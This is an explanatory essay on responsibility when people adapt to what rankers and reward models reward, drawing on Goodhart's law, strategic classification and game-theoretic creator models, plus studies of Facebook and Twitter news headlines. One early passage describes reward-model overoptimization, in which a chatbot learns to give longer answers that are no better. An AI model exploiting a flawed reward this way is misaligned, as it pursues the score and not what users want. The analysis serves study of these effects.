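# Who is responsible when people adapt to what a model rewards

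## What happens when people learn what a model rewards?

A ranker is a model that selects and orders the posts, videos or search results people see. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers during training, and the training pushes the chatbot toward answers that score well. A ranker learns its scoring rule from what people clicked and watched, and a reward model learns its rule from which of two answers people preferred. No one writes out a full definition of a good post or a good answer. The scoring rule a model learns is called its learned objective.

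People find out, roughly or exactly, what the model scores highly, and many change what they make. Their changed output becomes data for the next version of the model. If the result is bad, responsibility might lie with the company that deployed the model and chose what it learns from (the designer), the people whose output it scores (the producers), or the audience whose behavior it learned from.

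### Learning a score from behavior

The social network X is a useful example because it publishes its ranking code. The marketing news site PPC Land reported in January 2026 that the system ranks posts by the predicted probability that a user will engage with them, rather than by features that engineers design by hand. The code then gives each kind of engagement a weight. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) relays a Business Insider reporter's reading of the code: about 20 points when a user copies a post's link, 5 for a reply, 4 for a follow, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. If the score multiplies each weight by the chance of the action, a 1 percent chance of a copied link counts for as much as a 40 percent chance of a like. The predictions are based on users' past behavior, but the company controls the code that contains the weights.

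Hutchinson presents these numbers as a guide to posting. Eleven days later, Houghton (2026) explained to musicians in *X Opens Algorithm* what the code meant for native video, strings of replies and posts with links.

A reward model learns from more deliberate judgments. Raters compare answers to the same question, and the model learns to give higher scores to the ones they prefer. It can then score far more answers than the raters could read. But the scores can also come to reflect anything that tends to accompany preferred answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example in which informative answers are both better and longer. The reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and a chatbot trained against it will then produce longer answers that are no better.

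### Why a good measure goes bad

Both kinds of model involve an old problem: the evaluator cares about something that nobody can observe directly and has to score something visible instead. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, describe a restaurant on a review site that ranks places by their reviews and by how many people visit. The restaurant can raise both measures by improving its food or by paying people to write praise and check in at the door. The ranking may be a decent guide to food quality as long as no restaurant pays.

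Goodhart's law describes the general problem. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a pattern in past data tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can stop tracking its goal. In the regressional form, an evaluator who picks the top scorers also selects for errors that happened to raise their scores. In the extremal form, extreme scores may lie in a range where the usual relation between measure and goal never held. In the causal form, an evaluator who intervenes to raise the measure may break its causal link to the goal. In the adversarial form, other people pursuing their own goals cause the measure to fail.

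A musician who only wants listeners counts as "adversarial" in this sense, though the word suggests malice. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the mechanism with a possibly apocryphal story from colonial India. The British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras, some people began breeding cobras to collect it, and the country ended up with more snakes than before. Breeding had always been a possible source of dead cobras, but the amount of breeding hadn't varied until the bounty gave people a reason to change it.

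In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak law, under which pushing the measure too far does nothing more for the goal, from a strong law, under which it damages the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal, that is, on how often very large discrepancies occur. Damage is more likely when the discrepancy has a long tail.

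### A game in which the designer moves first

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) modeled this situation in a form that much later work has adopted, and gave the field its name. Brückner and Scheffer had published a close forerunner in 2011. The model is a Stackelberg game, in which one player publicly commits to a move and the other then responds. A player called Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting applicants. A player called Contestant, who knows the rule, can alter an application at a cost. Acceptance is worth +1 and rejection −1, so an applicant who would otherwise be rejected gains 2 by being accepted, and will alter the application whenever the changes needed cost less than 2. Jury wants a rule that still sorts applicants by what they were like before any alterations.

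Their motivating example is a school that notices that pupils from homes with many books do well. If the school admits children on that basis, parents can buy books nobody reads. Suppose the school wants the families who owned at least 100 books before the rule came out, each book costs 0.1, and a family will spend anything less than 2 to get in. A cutoff of 100 fails because every family with 81 or more will buy its way in. A cutoff of 119 admits exactly the families the school wants, because a family with 100 books will buy 19 more for 1.9, but a family with 99 won't spend 2 on the 20 it needs. However, families that started with 100 to 118 books now have to buy useless books to get in, and Jury's payoff leaves out that cost.

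A decade later, *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still sets the problem up this way, with a Contestant who always makes the best available reply. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, writes the reply in general terms as the value of the new score minus the cost of the change, and concedes that people seldom know the whole rule. Creators on X, who can read the code, come closer to full knowledge than most loan applicants do. Keeping the rule secret is a poor defense anyway. Hardt and colleagues point out that outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions, and Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favors insiders.

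The original game treats every change to an application as manipulation, which is too harsh. A student who responds to an exam by learning the material has also changed her score in response to the rule. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) call a change improvement if it raises both the score and the true outcome, and gaming if it raises only the score. Their example is an employer whose hiring model favors applicants with open-source contributions. Applicants who respond by writing more open-source code are improving if the work makes them better engineers, but gaming if good engineers merely happen to write more of it. The applicants do the same work in either case, so watching them doesn't reveal which it is. To measure a rule's effect, Miller and colleagues compare the average true outcome before and after people respond to it.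 If the average rises, the rule encourages improvement; if it falls or stays the same, the rule counts as encouraging gaming.

### A worked example

On an imaginary platform, each post has a quality *q* and an amount of bait *b*, such as a headline that promises more than the post delivers. A post draws *q* + 2*b* clicks. The ranker learned these two weights from older posts, a few of which happened to contain bait, and it gives each post exposure equal to its predicted clicks. Making a post takes the creator (*q*² + *b*²)/2 units of effort, so each further bit of quality or bait takes more effort than the last. The reader gets a value of *q* − *b*/2, because bait wastes time.

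Creators who do not know the weights assume that exposure follows quality. They maximize *q* − *q*²/2, which gives *q* = 1, and have no reason to add bait. Then the weights come out, and creators maximize

*q* + 2*b* − (*q*² + *b*²)/2.

The marginal reward is 1 for quality and 2 for bait, while the marginal effort is *q* for quality and *b* for bait. Quality therefore stays at 1, and bait rises to 2.

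| | Before creators know the weights | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Quality *q* | 1 | 1 |
| Bait *b* | 0 | 2 |
| Clicks | 1 | 5 |
| Creator's cost | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Creator's exposure minus cost | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Reader's value | 1 | 0 |

The ranker still predicts clicks exactly, but clicks are no longer connected to anything the reader wants. Bait is the equivalent of cobra breeding in this example. It could always produce clicks, but it stayed near zero until creators had a reason to increase it. The reader ends up with nothing, which is the kind of damage El-Mhamdi and Hoang call strong.

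Whether the creators have gamed the system depends on which outcome counts as the true one. If it is quality, they have, because quality has not changed. If it is the reader's value, the result is worse than gaming, because that value has fallen by 1. But clicks have risen by 4, and a platform that sells advertising by the click could call that improvement. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the labels "gaming" and "improvement" often carry a moral judgment, usually made from the standpoint of whoever operates the system. Below, both terms refer to the quality that the score is supposed to stand for.

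### Three routes from a model to its own data

Researchers use the word performativity for any causal influence of a prediction on the thing it predicts, and creators changing their posts is only one example. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace concern about it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast changes the economy and so undermines its own accuracy. For rankers and reward models, it helps to separate selection, adaptation and retraining.

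Selection doesn't require anyone to change their output. For example, of two posts written before the weights came out, one might have *q* = 1 and no bait, and the other *q* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.5. The ranker predicts 1 click for the honest post and 1.5 for the baited one, so it ranks the baited post higher, even though that post gives the reader 0.25 and the honest one gives 1. Prominence then adds to the effect. In an example from *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026), a video platform places videos with a high predicted watch time more prominently, and the better placement itself influences how long people watch.

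Selection can also change who produces the data. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, simulated a platform with 1,000 users in two groups of nearly equal size, one less interested in a certain video than the other. Users left if the system did not recommend the video to them, and the larger a group's share of the platform, the more likely a newcomer was to belong to it. After 10,000 steps, the less interested group had shrunk from 504 users to 89, though no user had tried to influence the system.

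The game describes adaptation, in which producers change what they make because of how the system scores it. Pagan and colleagues call this kind of feedback loop adversarial and divide such loops much as Miller and colleagues do, by whether people change themselves or only their visible features. For example, a college applicant can become better prepared for college, or can drill for the entrance test without becoming any better prepared.

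Retraining means fitting the model again on data gathered while the previous version was in use. Those data reflect earlier selection and adaptation, and they are incomplete. For example, a lender learns about repayment only from people who received a loan. On the imaginary platform, retraining doesn't help the reader. Clicks still equal *q* + 2*b*, so the new fit returns the old weights as long as the new posts vary a little.

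Feedback is not always harmful, though. In another of Pagan and colleagues' simulations, the system began by underestimating one group's interest, and the error disappeared as recommendations brought in more accurate observations. Retraining may also eventually stop changing the model. This happens at performative stability, when the model is already the best fit to the data its own deployment produces.

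The routes usually operate together, so they are hard to tell apart from outside. If a front page has more clickbait than last year's, the selection may have changed, the writing may have changed, or both.

### Four senses of "responsible"

People can be responsible for that front page in four senses. Causal responsibility means having contributed to the outcome. The usual first test is whether the outcome would have happened without the contribution, and contributions may come in degrees. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame or credit, and it normally depends on what people knew and what else they could reasonably have done. Legal responsibility is liability under the rules in force, which can apply to people who were not at fault and sometimes doesn't cover conduct that most people would condemn. Forward-looking responsibility is the duty to prevent or repair the outcome, and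 it can fall on someone who did nothing wrong.

On the imaginary platform, creators would have had no reason to post bait if the ranker had not rewarded it. If they had chosen not to post it, the ranker's weight on bait would not have changed their posts. And if readers had never clicked on bait, the ranker would not have learned that weight. By the simple causal test, then, all three parties are responsible.

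Blame may well fall on fewer people than contributed to the outcome. A reader who once clicked on a silly headline could hardly have foreseen how a model would use that click. A designer who knew of Goodhart's law and deployed the ranker anyway is more to blame than one who was surprised by the clickbait. Perhaps nobody is legally liable, if exaggerated headlines break no rule.

The duty to fix the problem depends heavily on who is able to fix it. A creator who stops using bait while others continue drops from 5 units of exposure to 1, ends up 2 units worse off after costs, and doesn't change any other post on the platform. The designer can change the weight on bait for everyone at once.

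## What does theory predict creators will make for a ranker?

On the imaginary platform, a post's exposure depended only on the post itself, but creators on a real platform compete for limited attention, so the best thing to make depends on what everyone else is making. Game theorists therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no creator can gain by changing only their own. The ranker in effect rewards whatever creators make at an equilibrium.

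### Niche content or broad appeal

*Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) describes each user by a vector, a list of numbers showing how much the user cares about each attribute of content. Each item has a vector showing how much of each attribute it offers. An item's value to a user is the dot product of the two vectors, which is found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. If the attributes are comedy and drama, a film with the vector (0.6, 0.8) is worth 0.6 to a user at (1, 0), who cares only about comedy, and 0.8 to a user at (0, 1), who cares only about drama. The ranker shows each user the item with the highest dot product.

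The direction of an item's vector represents its genre, and the length represents its quality. A producer earns 1 for every user who sees the item and pays a one-time cost equal to the length raised to the power *β*, where *β* is at least 1. A higher *β* makes the cost rise more steeply with quality.

With one user and two producers, no fixed pair of choices is stable, because a producer who ties with a rival can win outright by being very slightly better. The equilibrium is therefore mixed, meaning that each producer draws a quality at random. The chance that a rival's quality falls below *p* is *p*^*β*, which equals the cost of producing quality *p*. Every quality from 0 to 1 then earns zero profit on average, so competition uses up the whole reward. Producers needn't literally choose at random, since the randomness stands for differences between them that their rivals can't predict.

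Suppose one user likes only comedy and another likes only drama. A film worth 1 to both sits at (1, 1), has length √2 and costs 2^(*β*/2). Two separate films, each worth 1 to one user, cost 2 in total. The single film costs less than the two separate films when *β* is below 2 and more when *β* is above 2. At *β* = 4, for example, it costs 4.

Jagadeesan and colleagues turn this intuition into a theorem. For two equally large groups whose tastes lie at an angle *θ*, producers specialize when *β* exceeds

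*β*\* = 2 / (1 − cos *θ*).

The threshold is 2 for tastes at right angles and 4 for tastes 60 degrees apart, and it grows without limit as the two groups' tastes become alike. It doesn't depend on the number of producers. Below it, everyone makes the same genre, the one that maximizes the product of the users' values, so every group gets something. Above it, as long as the number of producers is finite, they spread over infinitely many blends of comedy and drama instead of splitting neatly into the two.

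Specialization can also make production profitable. With two producers and the two users above, every item costs 2/*β* to make in one equilibrium. Each producer wins one user on average, so its expected profit is 1 − 2/*β*, or one half when *β* = 4. When all producers make one genre, profit is always zero. A producer whose rival is probably making something else has less need to spend everything on quality. The effect on users is therefore unclear, because they get content closer to their tastes but perhaps of lower quality. The profit also shrinks as more producers enter, because they share a fixed number of users.

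Producers know their own costs, but the ranker learns how users' tastes vary, and the designer chooses how many attributes it learns. Jagadeesan and colleagues estimated the threshold for specialization on MovieLens, a public set of 100,000 film ratings by 943 users. It generally fell as the number of attributes rose, because users then had more ways to differ. A designer who adds attributes to improve predictions may therefore also push producers into niches. The designer could estimate that effect in advance, but a single producer could not.

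### Why exploration can make content more alike

*Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2022) uses the same kind of vectors but fixes each vector's length at 1, so producers choose only a direction. A parameter called the temperature controls how the ranker spreads exposure. At zero, the highest-scoring item gets all of it, and at higher temperatures lower-scoring items get more. Platforms often spread exposure deliberately to learn about items they know little about, which is called exploration.

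Hron and colleagues prove that heavy exploration, set by a high enough temperature, discourages unusual content. At such temperatures, if all producers aim at the average user, none of them can gain more than a trivial amount by doing something else. A niche item succeeds only if it reliably reaches its niche, and heavy exploration keeps showing that audience other things. At low temperatures, producers seek out niches and defend them, or there may be no equilibrium in fixed items, in which case producers could keep changing their content indefinitely. Exploration also affects how much creators publish. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (2024) treats the strength of exploration as a way to trade users' short-term satisfaction against creators' long-term engagement.

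Platforms usually test a new ranker on a random slice of their users. These tests measure adaptation poorly because creators also serve users outside the slice and take time to respond. Hron and colleagues propose auditing the ranker before launch. They trained rankers on MovieLens and on LastFM, a music-listening dataset, then moved each simulated producer's item step by step in whatever direction raised its exposure. At the highest temperature they tried, the producers clustered together on both datasets. On MovieLens, where 71 percent of users were men, longer vectors led producers to aim their content more heavily at men.

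Designers can run this audit because they have the ranker and the data, which creators and outside researchers usually lack. That makes it harder for designers to claim they did not foresee at least the general direction in which content moves. But Hron and colleagues caution against treating the predictions as definitive, and note that creators could use the same simulation to game a ranker.

### Clickbait and quality together

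Both of these models assume that the ranker's score measures what the user wants. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) drops that assumption. Each creator chooses an amount of quality, *q*, and an amount of "gaming tricks" such as bait, *b*. Then a user arrives, and the ranker picks the item with the most engagement among those the user would accept. The user accepts an item only if its value is at least zero. A creator earns 1 for being shown, minus the cost of making the item.

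In the simplest version, engagement is *q* + *b*, the cost is *q* + *γb* with *γ* below 1, and the user's value is

*q* − *b*/*t* + *α*.

Here *t* is the user's tolerance for bait and *α* is the value of a post that took no effort. The reader on the imaginary platform, who got *q* − *b*/2, has *t* = 2 and *α* = 0. The creators there ended up at *q* = 1 and *b* = 2, which gives the reader a value of zero. If readers leave when their value falls below zero, a creator who doubles the bait to 4 must also double the quality to 2 to keep them.

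This is why gaming and quality can rise together. Immorlica and colleagues prove that if all users have the same tolerance for bait and adding it takes effort or money, then at equilibrium an item with more bait never has lower quality than an item with less. When tolerances differ, they prove this only for items aimed at the same group of users. They also found in survey data on Twitter that angrier tweets had slightly more likes, with a rank correlation of 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed. But likes are a form of engagement, so this is weak evidence about quality.

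The model has an exact solution when there are two creators and every reader has *t* = 2 and *α* = 1. If bait is free, a creator with quality *q* adds bait up to the reader's limit of 2(1 + *q*), and equilibrium quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The table gives averages for the post the reader sees.

| Ranking rule | Quality | Bait | Engagement | Reader's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement, bait free | 0.67 | 3.33 | 4.00 | 0 |
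| By engagement, bait costs 0.5 per unit | 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| By quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| At random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Immorlica and colleagues prove that users do better with random recommendations than with engagement ranking when all users have the same tolerance for bait and *α* is positive. Random recommendations give creators no reason to make an effort, but also no reason to add bait. For users with two different levels of tolerance, Immorlica and colleagues construct some examples where random recommendations are better for users and others where engagement ranking is.

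They also show that users can end up with lower-quality content when bait takes more effort to make, because creators put effort into bait that would otherwise have gone into quality. They infer that publishing a ranking algorithm, as X does, may raise quality by sparing creators the effort of working out how to game it. This advice calls for some caution, because in the table, making bait effortless raises quality from 0 to 0.67 but lowers the reader's value from 0.33 to 0, as the extra bait cancels the benefit.

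### How ranking by engagement can lose engagement

In the table, ranking by engagement produces the most engagement. In the linear model, this always holds when users are equally tolerant of bait and *α* is large enough, but it can fail when their tolerance differs. Suppose that adding bait takes no effort and *α* is still 1, but half the readers tolerate almost no bait and the other half have *t* = 0.5. A baited post loses the strict readers, and an honest post usually loses the tolerant ones to a baited rival. Each creator is then competing for roughly half the audience, which is too few readers to justify much effort on quality.

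At equilibrium, average engagement is about 0.41 under engagement ranking and 0.67 under quality ranking, counting readers who walk away as zero. The average quality that readers consume is about 0.20 under engagement ranking and 0.67 under quality ranking. For any fixed set of posts, engagement ranking produces at least as much engagement as quality ranking, because it gives each reader the most engaging post that the reader will accept. It produces less here because creators make different posts under the two rankings.

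Variety among readers isn't enough to produce the reversal. If the tolerant half had *t* = 2 instead, they would put up with so much bait that engagement ranking would win, by 1.05 to 0.67. Immorlica and colleagues prove the reversal for a large number of suitably spaced tolerance levels, so a designer has to check whether it occurs in a particular case rather than assume it does.

Creators in this model know how users feel about bait, so each can foresee that a heavily baited post will give its reader little benefit, but none can do much about the overall result. A designer who compares rankers on existing posts will always find engagement ranking ahead. The designer can foresee the loss only by reasoning about how creators will respond, and that reasoning has been public since January 2024. Acting on it is harder, because platforms can't observe quality directly and would need other information,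 such as user feedback.

### Poor recommendations that pay for better content

A platform may also deliberately recommend things people don't want. Chen, Li and Preuss (2026), in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, model a platform that earns its revenue from advertising and rewards creators with exposure. A creator's quality is ability multiplied by effort, and effort depends on how much attention the platform promises. Viewers give up something whenever they attend to content or an advertisement.

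For example, suppose a creator puts in one unit of effort per viewer, each unit of effort produces one unit of quality, and watching subtracts 2 from a viewer's gain. One viewer values each unit of quality at 3 and another at 0.5. If the platform shows the item only to the first viewer, its quality is 1 and that viewer gains 3 − 2 = 1. If the platform shows it to both, its quality rises to 2, so the first viewer gains 6 − 2 = 4 and the second gains 1 − 2 = −1, for a total of 3.

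Chen and colleagues call the second viewer's attention a subsidy. That viewer keeps scrolling as long as the feed as a whole is worth the time. Their model has only one period, so the subsidy improves current content rather than supporting beginners who may improve later. *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (2025) is closer to the beginner's case. In its model, the platform has to make quality worthwhile when new creators decide how much to invest, before the platform knows how good they are.

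Under the best policy for the platform, creators below a certain ability get no exposure, while those just above it get a substantial amount. Chen and colleagues call this an attention cliff. It occurs because creators with a tiny audience would put in so little effort that the result wouldn't be worth anyone's time. The platform shows the most able creators even to viewers with no interest in their subject.

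In this model the designer knowingly makes bad matches to subsidize creators, but Chen and colleagues find that a planner who cared only about viewers' welfare would do the same. A platform that knowingly shows someone an unwanted video is therefore not necessarily putting revenue first. When viewers' tastes and creators' abilities are private, the platform can't turn all of the viewers' benefit into advertising revenue, and under some further conditions it supports fewer creators than the planner would. The argument doesn't excuse clickbait, because the platform in the model observes quality and rewards only that, which leaves creators no way to win exposure with bait.

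### If creators don't know the rule

Hron and colleagues assume that producers are rational, know everything relevant and can place their item's vector wherever they like. They call the last assumption probably the least realistic. A YouTube creator can't see the vectors, but can study detailed audience statistics, copy successful rivals and experiment. Hron and colleagues consider full knowledge an imperfect but reasonable approximation for professionals with money at stake.

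Other creators work from guesses. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026), a study of how creators moderate comments, describes earlier research in which some creators concluded from experience that algorithms favor provocative content and adjusted their own accordingly. Some suspected that toxic comments helped. If beliefs like these are wrong, creators are adapting to a reward that doesn't exist. A simulation that uses the ranker's actual rule would miss this, so the designer would also have to find out what creators believe.

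The platform's knowledge is imperfect too. *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* (2025) models creators as competing on the platform's noisy estimates of what users like, while users' benefit depends on what they actually like. Even a creator who knows exactly what the ranker rewards may therefore make content that fits its errors rather than users' tastes.

### If tastes change as well

The models described so far hold users' tastes fixed. In *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2024) let recommendations change what users like while creators change their content to attract more users. They prove that the system in their model always polarizes and loses diversity. Common methods of promoting diversity don't prevent this, but limiting recommendations to the most relevant items can. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion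 Clusterization* (2026) assumes that creators get feedback only from the people who consume their content, which is one reason creators and their audiences might drift together.

If people's tastes change with what they are shown, the designer will find it harder to predict what creators will make. The angle *θ* in the specialization threshold, for instance, would depend on what the ranker had been showing people. Changing tastes also weaken the defense that a ranker merely gives the audience what it wants, since some of those wants may come from earlier recommendations.

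### If creators never reach an equilibrium

*PPA-Game* (2024) points out that many studies of competing creators examine the properties of equilibria but largely overlook whether creators reach them. That depends partly on the ranking rule. According to *On the Convergence of No-Regret Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (2024), designers can choose a rule that lets publishers learn an equilibrium by trial and error. In *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026), simulated publishers took turns making changes that improved their own results, and they reached an equilibrium in every run under two rankers designed to diversify search results. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (2026) shows that the same kind of step-by-step improvement may never settle when a system retrieves documents and then writes its own answer.

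If creators never settle, a designer may be able to predict that content will keep changing but not what it will change into. The equilibrium calculations above would then be a poor guide to what appears on the platform in any given month. But the ranking rule partly determines whether creators can settle, so the designer could test for this instability before launch.

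## How much of the change in content is the ranker's doing?

In theory, a ranker can change what people make. To measure how much it has, researchers have to estimate what producers would have made under a different ranker or none. A before-and-after comparison isn't enough, because the news and the readers also change.

Engagement can also rise without producers adapting. Twitter replaced its newest-first timeline with a ranked one in March 2016. Within 30 days, likes on German newspapers' tweets rose by 20 percent and retweets by 15 percent, according to research by Erwan Dujeancourt and Marcel Garz that Jönköping University summarized in *The effects of algorithmic content selection on user engagement with news* (2024). Selection alone could explain this, because a ranker that shows each tweet to the people most likely to enjoy it will raise likes even if newspapers don't change what they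 write. It is also possible to make the opposite mistake and attribute a change in supply to the ranker. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) lists changes in the supply of news among the things a study of news visibility has to control for.

### The same story in print and online

Newspapers offer a good comparison because they publish many of the same articles on paper, where no ranker decides who sees them. In the working paper *Platforms as Editors*, Shen (2025) matched the print and online headlines of articles in eleven major US newspapers from 2017 to 2024 and linked them to the newspapers' Facebook posts. Shen scored each headline's political slant by its phrases. Phrases that Democrats in Congress use more than Republicans count as negative, and phrases that Republicans use more count as positive. A language model separately scored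 each headline's sentiment, meaning how negative or positive its tone is.

On average, online headlines were more negative in tone than print ones and further to the left, except at The Wall Street Journal, where they were further to the right. But about 90 percent of the roughly 406,000 pairs that Shen compared had the same slant score in both versions, nearly always zero. The scores are also crude. In Shen's own example, a New York Times headline about a plan to "Repeal the Affordable Care Act" scored −7.17 online, while the print version, about "Dismantling the Care Act," scored 0. Some readers would find the print version more loaded.

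On July 19, 2022, Facebook announced that it had changed its algorithm to reduce political content in people's feeds. Shen used the slant of each print headline as a sign of how political the story was, and measured how the gap in slant between the headline and its Facebook post varied with it. In the three weeks before the announcement, the gap was 0.71 points larger for each extra point of print slant, compared with 0.41 points in the three weeks after. The drop was about as large over two weeks and smaller over four. The gap in sentiment didn't measurably change, which makes sense if editors were reacting to a change about politics.

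Other checks also suggest that editors were reacting to the ranking rather than to readers. Average views per post fell by 27 percent, but comments and shares per view stayed about the same, and the newspapers posted as often as before. Shen ran the same test on dates when Facebook had announced nothing and found no effect.

Shen's additional regressions show that, for stories with a slanted print headline, Facebook posts became more slanted after the announcement because editors rewrote the headlines less. Before the announcement, a post carried about a third of a point of slant for each point in the print headline. Afterwards it carried more than 0.6. Shen's explanation is that reworking a political headline takes the same effort as before but gains less once Facebook shows the post to fewer people, so editors leave it alone. That is still adaptation, and it suggests that some of the earlier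 rewriting was for Facebook's benefit. The three-week comparison covers 3,202 posts, and the evidence can't show whether the effect lasted beyond a month.

### Separating readers' tastes from the ranker's

The event study doesn't separate the ranker's effect on slant from the effect of readers' preferences. To estimate each, Shen builds a model of readers, the ranker and newspapers and fits it to data on Facebook posts.

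Separating the ranker's effect from the readers' requires counting both views and engagement. Facebook records a view when a post appears on someone's screen, which Shen attributes to the ranker alone. The reader then decides whether to comment or share. If slanted posts draw more comments and shares per view, readers prefer slant. If those posts also get more views than that preference would explain, the ranker is giving them an additional boost.

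In the model, a reader's inclination to engage with a post of slant *s* includes the terms

*α*(*s* − *λ*)² − *β*(*s* − *μ*)².

*λ* is the slant the reader expects from that newspaper, and *μ* is the reader's own position. The first term is a bonus for surprise, as when a liberal newspaper publishes something conservative. The second is a penalty for being far from the reader's position. The ranker's score for the post contains the same two terms with separate weights, plus *ζ* times the benefit the reader can expect from the post.

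For the period before the 2022 change, Shen estimates the readers' weights at 0.23 for surprise and 0.33 for agreement, the ranker's direct weights at 0.19 and 0.24, and *ζ* at about 2.2. Shen treats the direct weights as roughly equal to the readers' weights and *ζ* as contributing roughly twice the readers' weights, and concludes that Facebook overweighted readers' taste for slant by a factor of nearly three.

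That sum looks too high. In the formula, *ζ* multiplies log(1 + *e*^*W*), where *W* is the reader's inclination to engage. When *W* rises slightly, this expression rises by that amount times the chance that the reader engages. From 2017 to early 2022, comments and shares on news posts came to about 0.5 percent of views. At that rate, *ζ* adds about 2.2 × 0.005, or 0.01 times the readers' weights, instead of 2 times. The ranker's total weight on slant would then be a little lower than the readers' own. Shen's estimates still imply that the ranker rewarded slant directly, but they don't clearly support the factor of three.

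### What the 90 percent depends on

Shen then uses the model to calculate what newspapers would do if Facebook removed parts of the ranker.

| Change to the ranker | Reduction in removable slant |
|---|---|
| No direct weight on slant | 90% |
| No weight on engagement | 16% |
| Neither | 100% |

The first two figures add up to more than the third, which often happens when causes work together. They are shares of the removable slant, not of all the slant in online headlines. Shen sets this maximum by simulating a world in which neither readers nor the ranker responds to slant. Some added slant remains in that simulation because the model treats part of each newspaper's choice as random.

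The 90 percent figure depends heavily on why newspapers add slant. Shen estimates that they do it to gain views and place no significant value on comments and shares. But the model includes few other motives. It leaves out editors who word online headlines to please subscribers or to do well in search engines, although Shen notes that newspapers were hiring search editors during these years. Once views are the only motive, the 100 percent in the last row follows almost automatically, because nobody would add slant that couldn't affect views.

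Shen also treats the print headline as what a newspaper would have written without the ranker. But a newspaper might write different headlines for the web even if Facebook didn't exist. Online readers may differ from print readers, and an online headline often has to persuade people to open an article that a print reader can already see.

The model's treatment of views could also lead it to count some of readers' demand as the ranker's doing. This would happen if Facebook also predicted clicks or time spent reading, and readers spent more time on slanted posts. Shen acknowledges that if Facebook's designers only wanted to maximize engagement, the ranker's direct weights on slant could be errors from training. The designers would then have rewarded slant unintentionally.

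Finally, the simulations hold readers' tastes and newspapers' editing costs fixed. That is reasonable for a small change to the ranker, but less so for one that removes most of the reward for slant, since tastes may depend on what people have been shown. The event study is therefore better evidence that Facebook's ranking affected headlines than the 90 percent figure is of the size of the effect.

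### Updates meant to improve the news

How people adapt depends on what the designer rewards. In December 2013 and August 2014, Facebook updated its ranking to show people more quality content from news publishers and fewer uninformative posts. In *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook*, Garz and Szucs (2023) compared German newspapers' Facebook posts with their print editions. They found that the newspapers posted about 30 percent more substantive political news on Facebook than they would have without the updates.

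The increase was politically balanced, except that coverage of the Left Party, which had been underrepresented, grew disproportionately. As a result, each newspaper's posts became less concentrated on a few political viewpoints, by about half a standard deviation on the indices that Garz and Szucs used. However, the increase was in the number of posts, so a newspaper could have achieved it by sharing more of the articles it would have written anyway. Facebook users would still have had more political news to read.

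In December 2017, Facebook also tried penalizing one kind of gaming by demoting "engagement bait," such as posts that ask people to like or share them. Chiou and Tucker (2025), in *Algorithms and Online News*, compared how many visits 136 news sites received from Facebook and from Twitter, which made no such change. Visits from Facebook fell by about 14 percent relative to visits from Twitter, though the estimate is only weakly significant. Newer sites lost more, perhaps because they had relied more on bait. Sites that were better at attracting search traffic recovered sooner.

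One would expect a quick recovery from sites that know how to adapt. But Chiou and Tucker measured traffic, so they can't say whether those sites dropped the bait, improved their articles or found a new trick. They also found that people logged off Facebook less, relative to Twitter, after the demotion, which they take as a sign that the feed had improved.

### More attention, more posts

A platform can study producers more directly by randomly changing how much attention they get. *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) reports an experiment on 4.9 million Twitter users in September 2021. For two weeks, Twitter multiplied the ranking scores of one third of them by 16, so that their tweets appeared higher in other people's feeds. The users didn't know about the boost and couldn't see how often Twitter showed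 their tweets, only the likes, retweets and replies.

In the two weeks after the boost ended, boosted users wrote 0.66 more tweets on average than the others, who wrote about 38. They also spent about 1 percent more time on Twitter. The effect was small partly because the boost did little for most people. It raised the average number of likes, retweets and replies from 269 to 724, but the median user got 8 with or without it.

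Mummalaneni and colleagues estimated how different kinds of users respond to one additional like, retweet or reply. The median response was about 7 extra seconds on Twitter over two weeks. Among the most responsive 1 percent, the average was more than 2 minutes. These users tended to have older accounts and more followers, but to visit less regularly. The effect on tweeting was also uneven, with an average of 0.042 extra tweets and a median of 0.009.

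The experiment measured the amount of activity, so it doesn't show whether people wrote different tweets. The boost also applied to everything a user posted, which gave no one a reason to prefer one kind of tweet to another. On the imaginary platform from the first section, this would be like doubling a creator's exposure whatever the post contained. The creator would then put in twice as much quality and twice as much bait, and the mix would stay the same.

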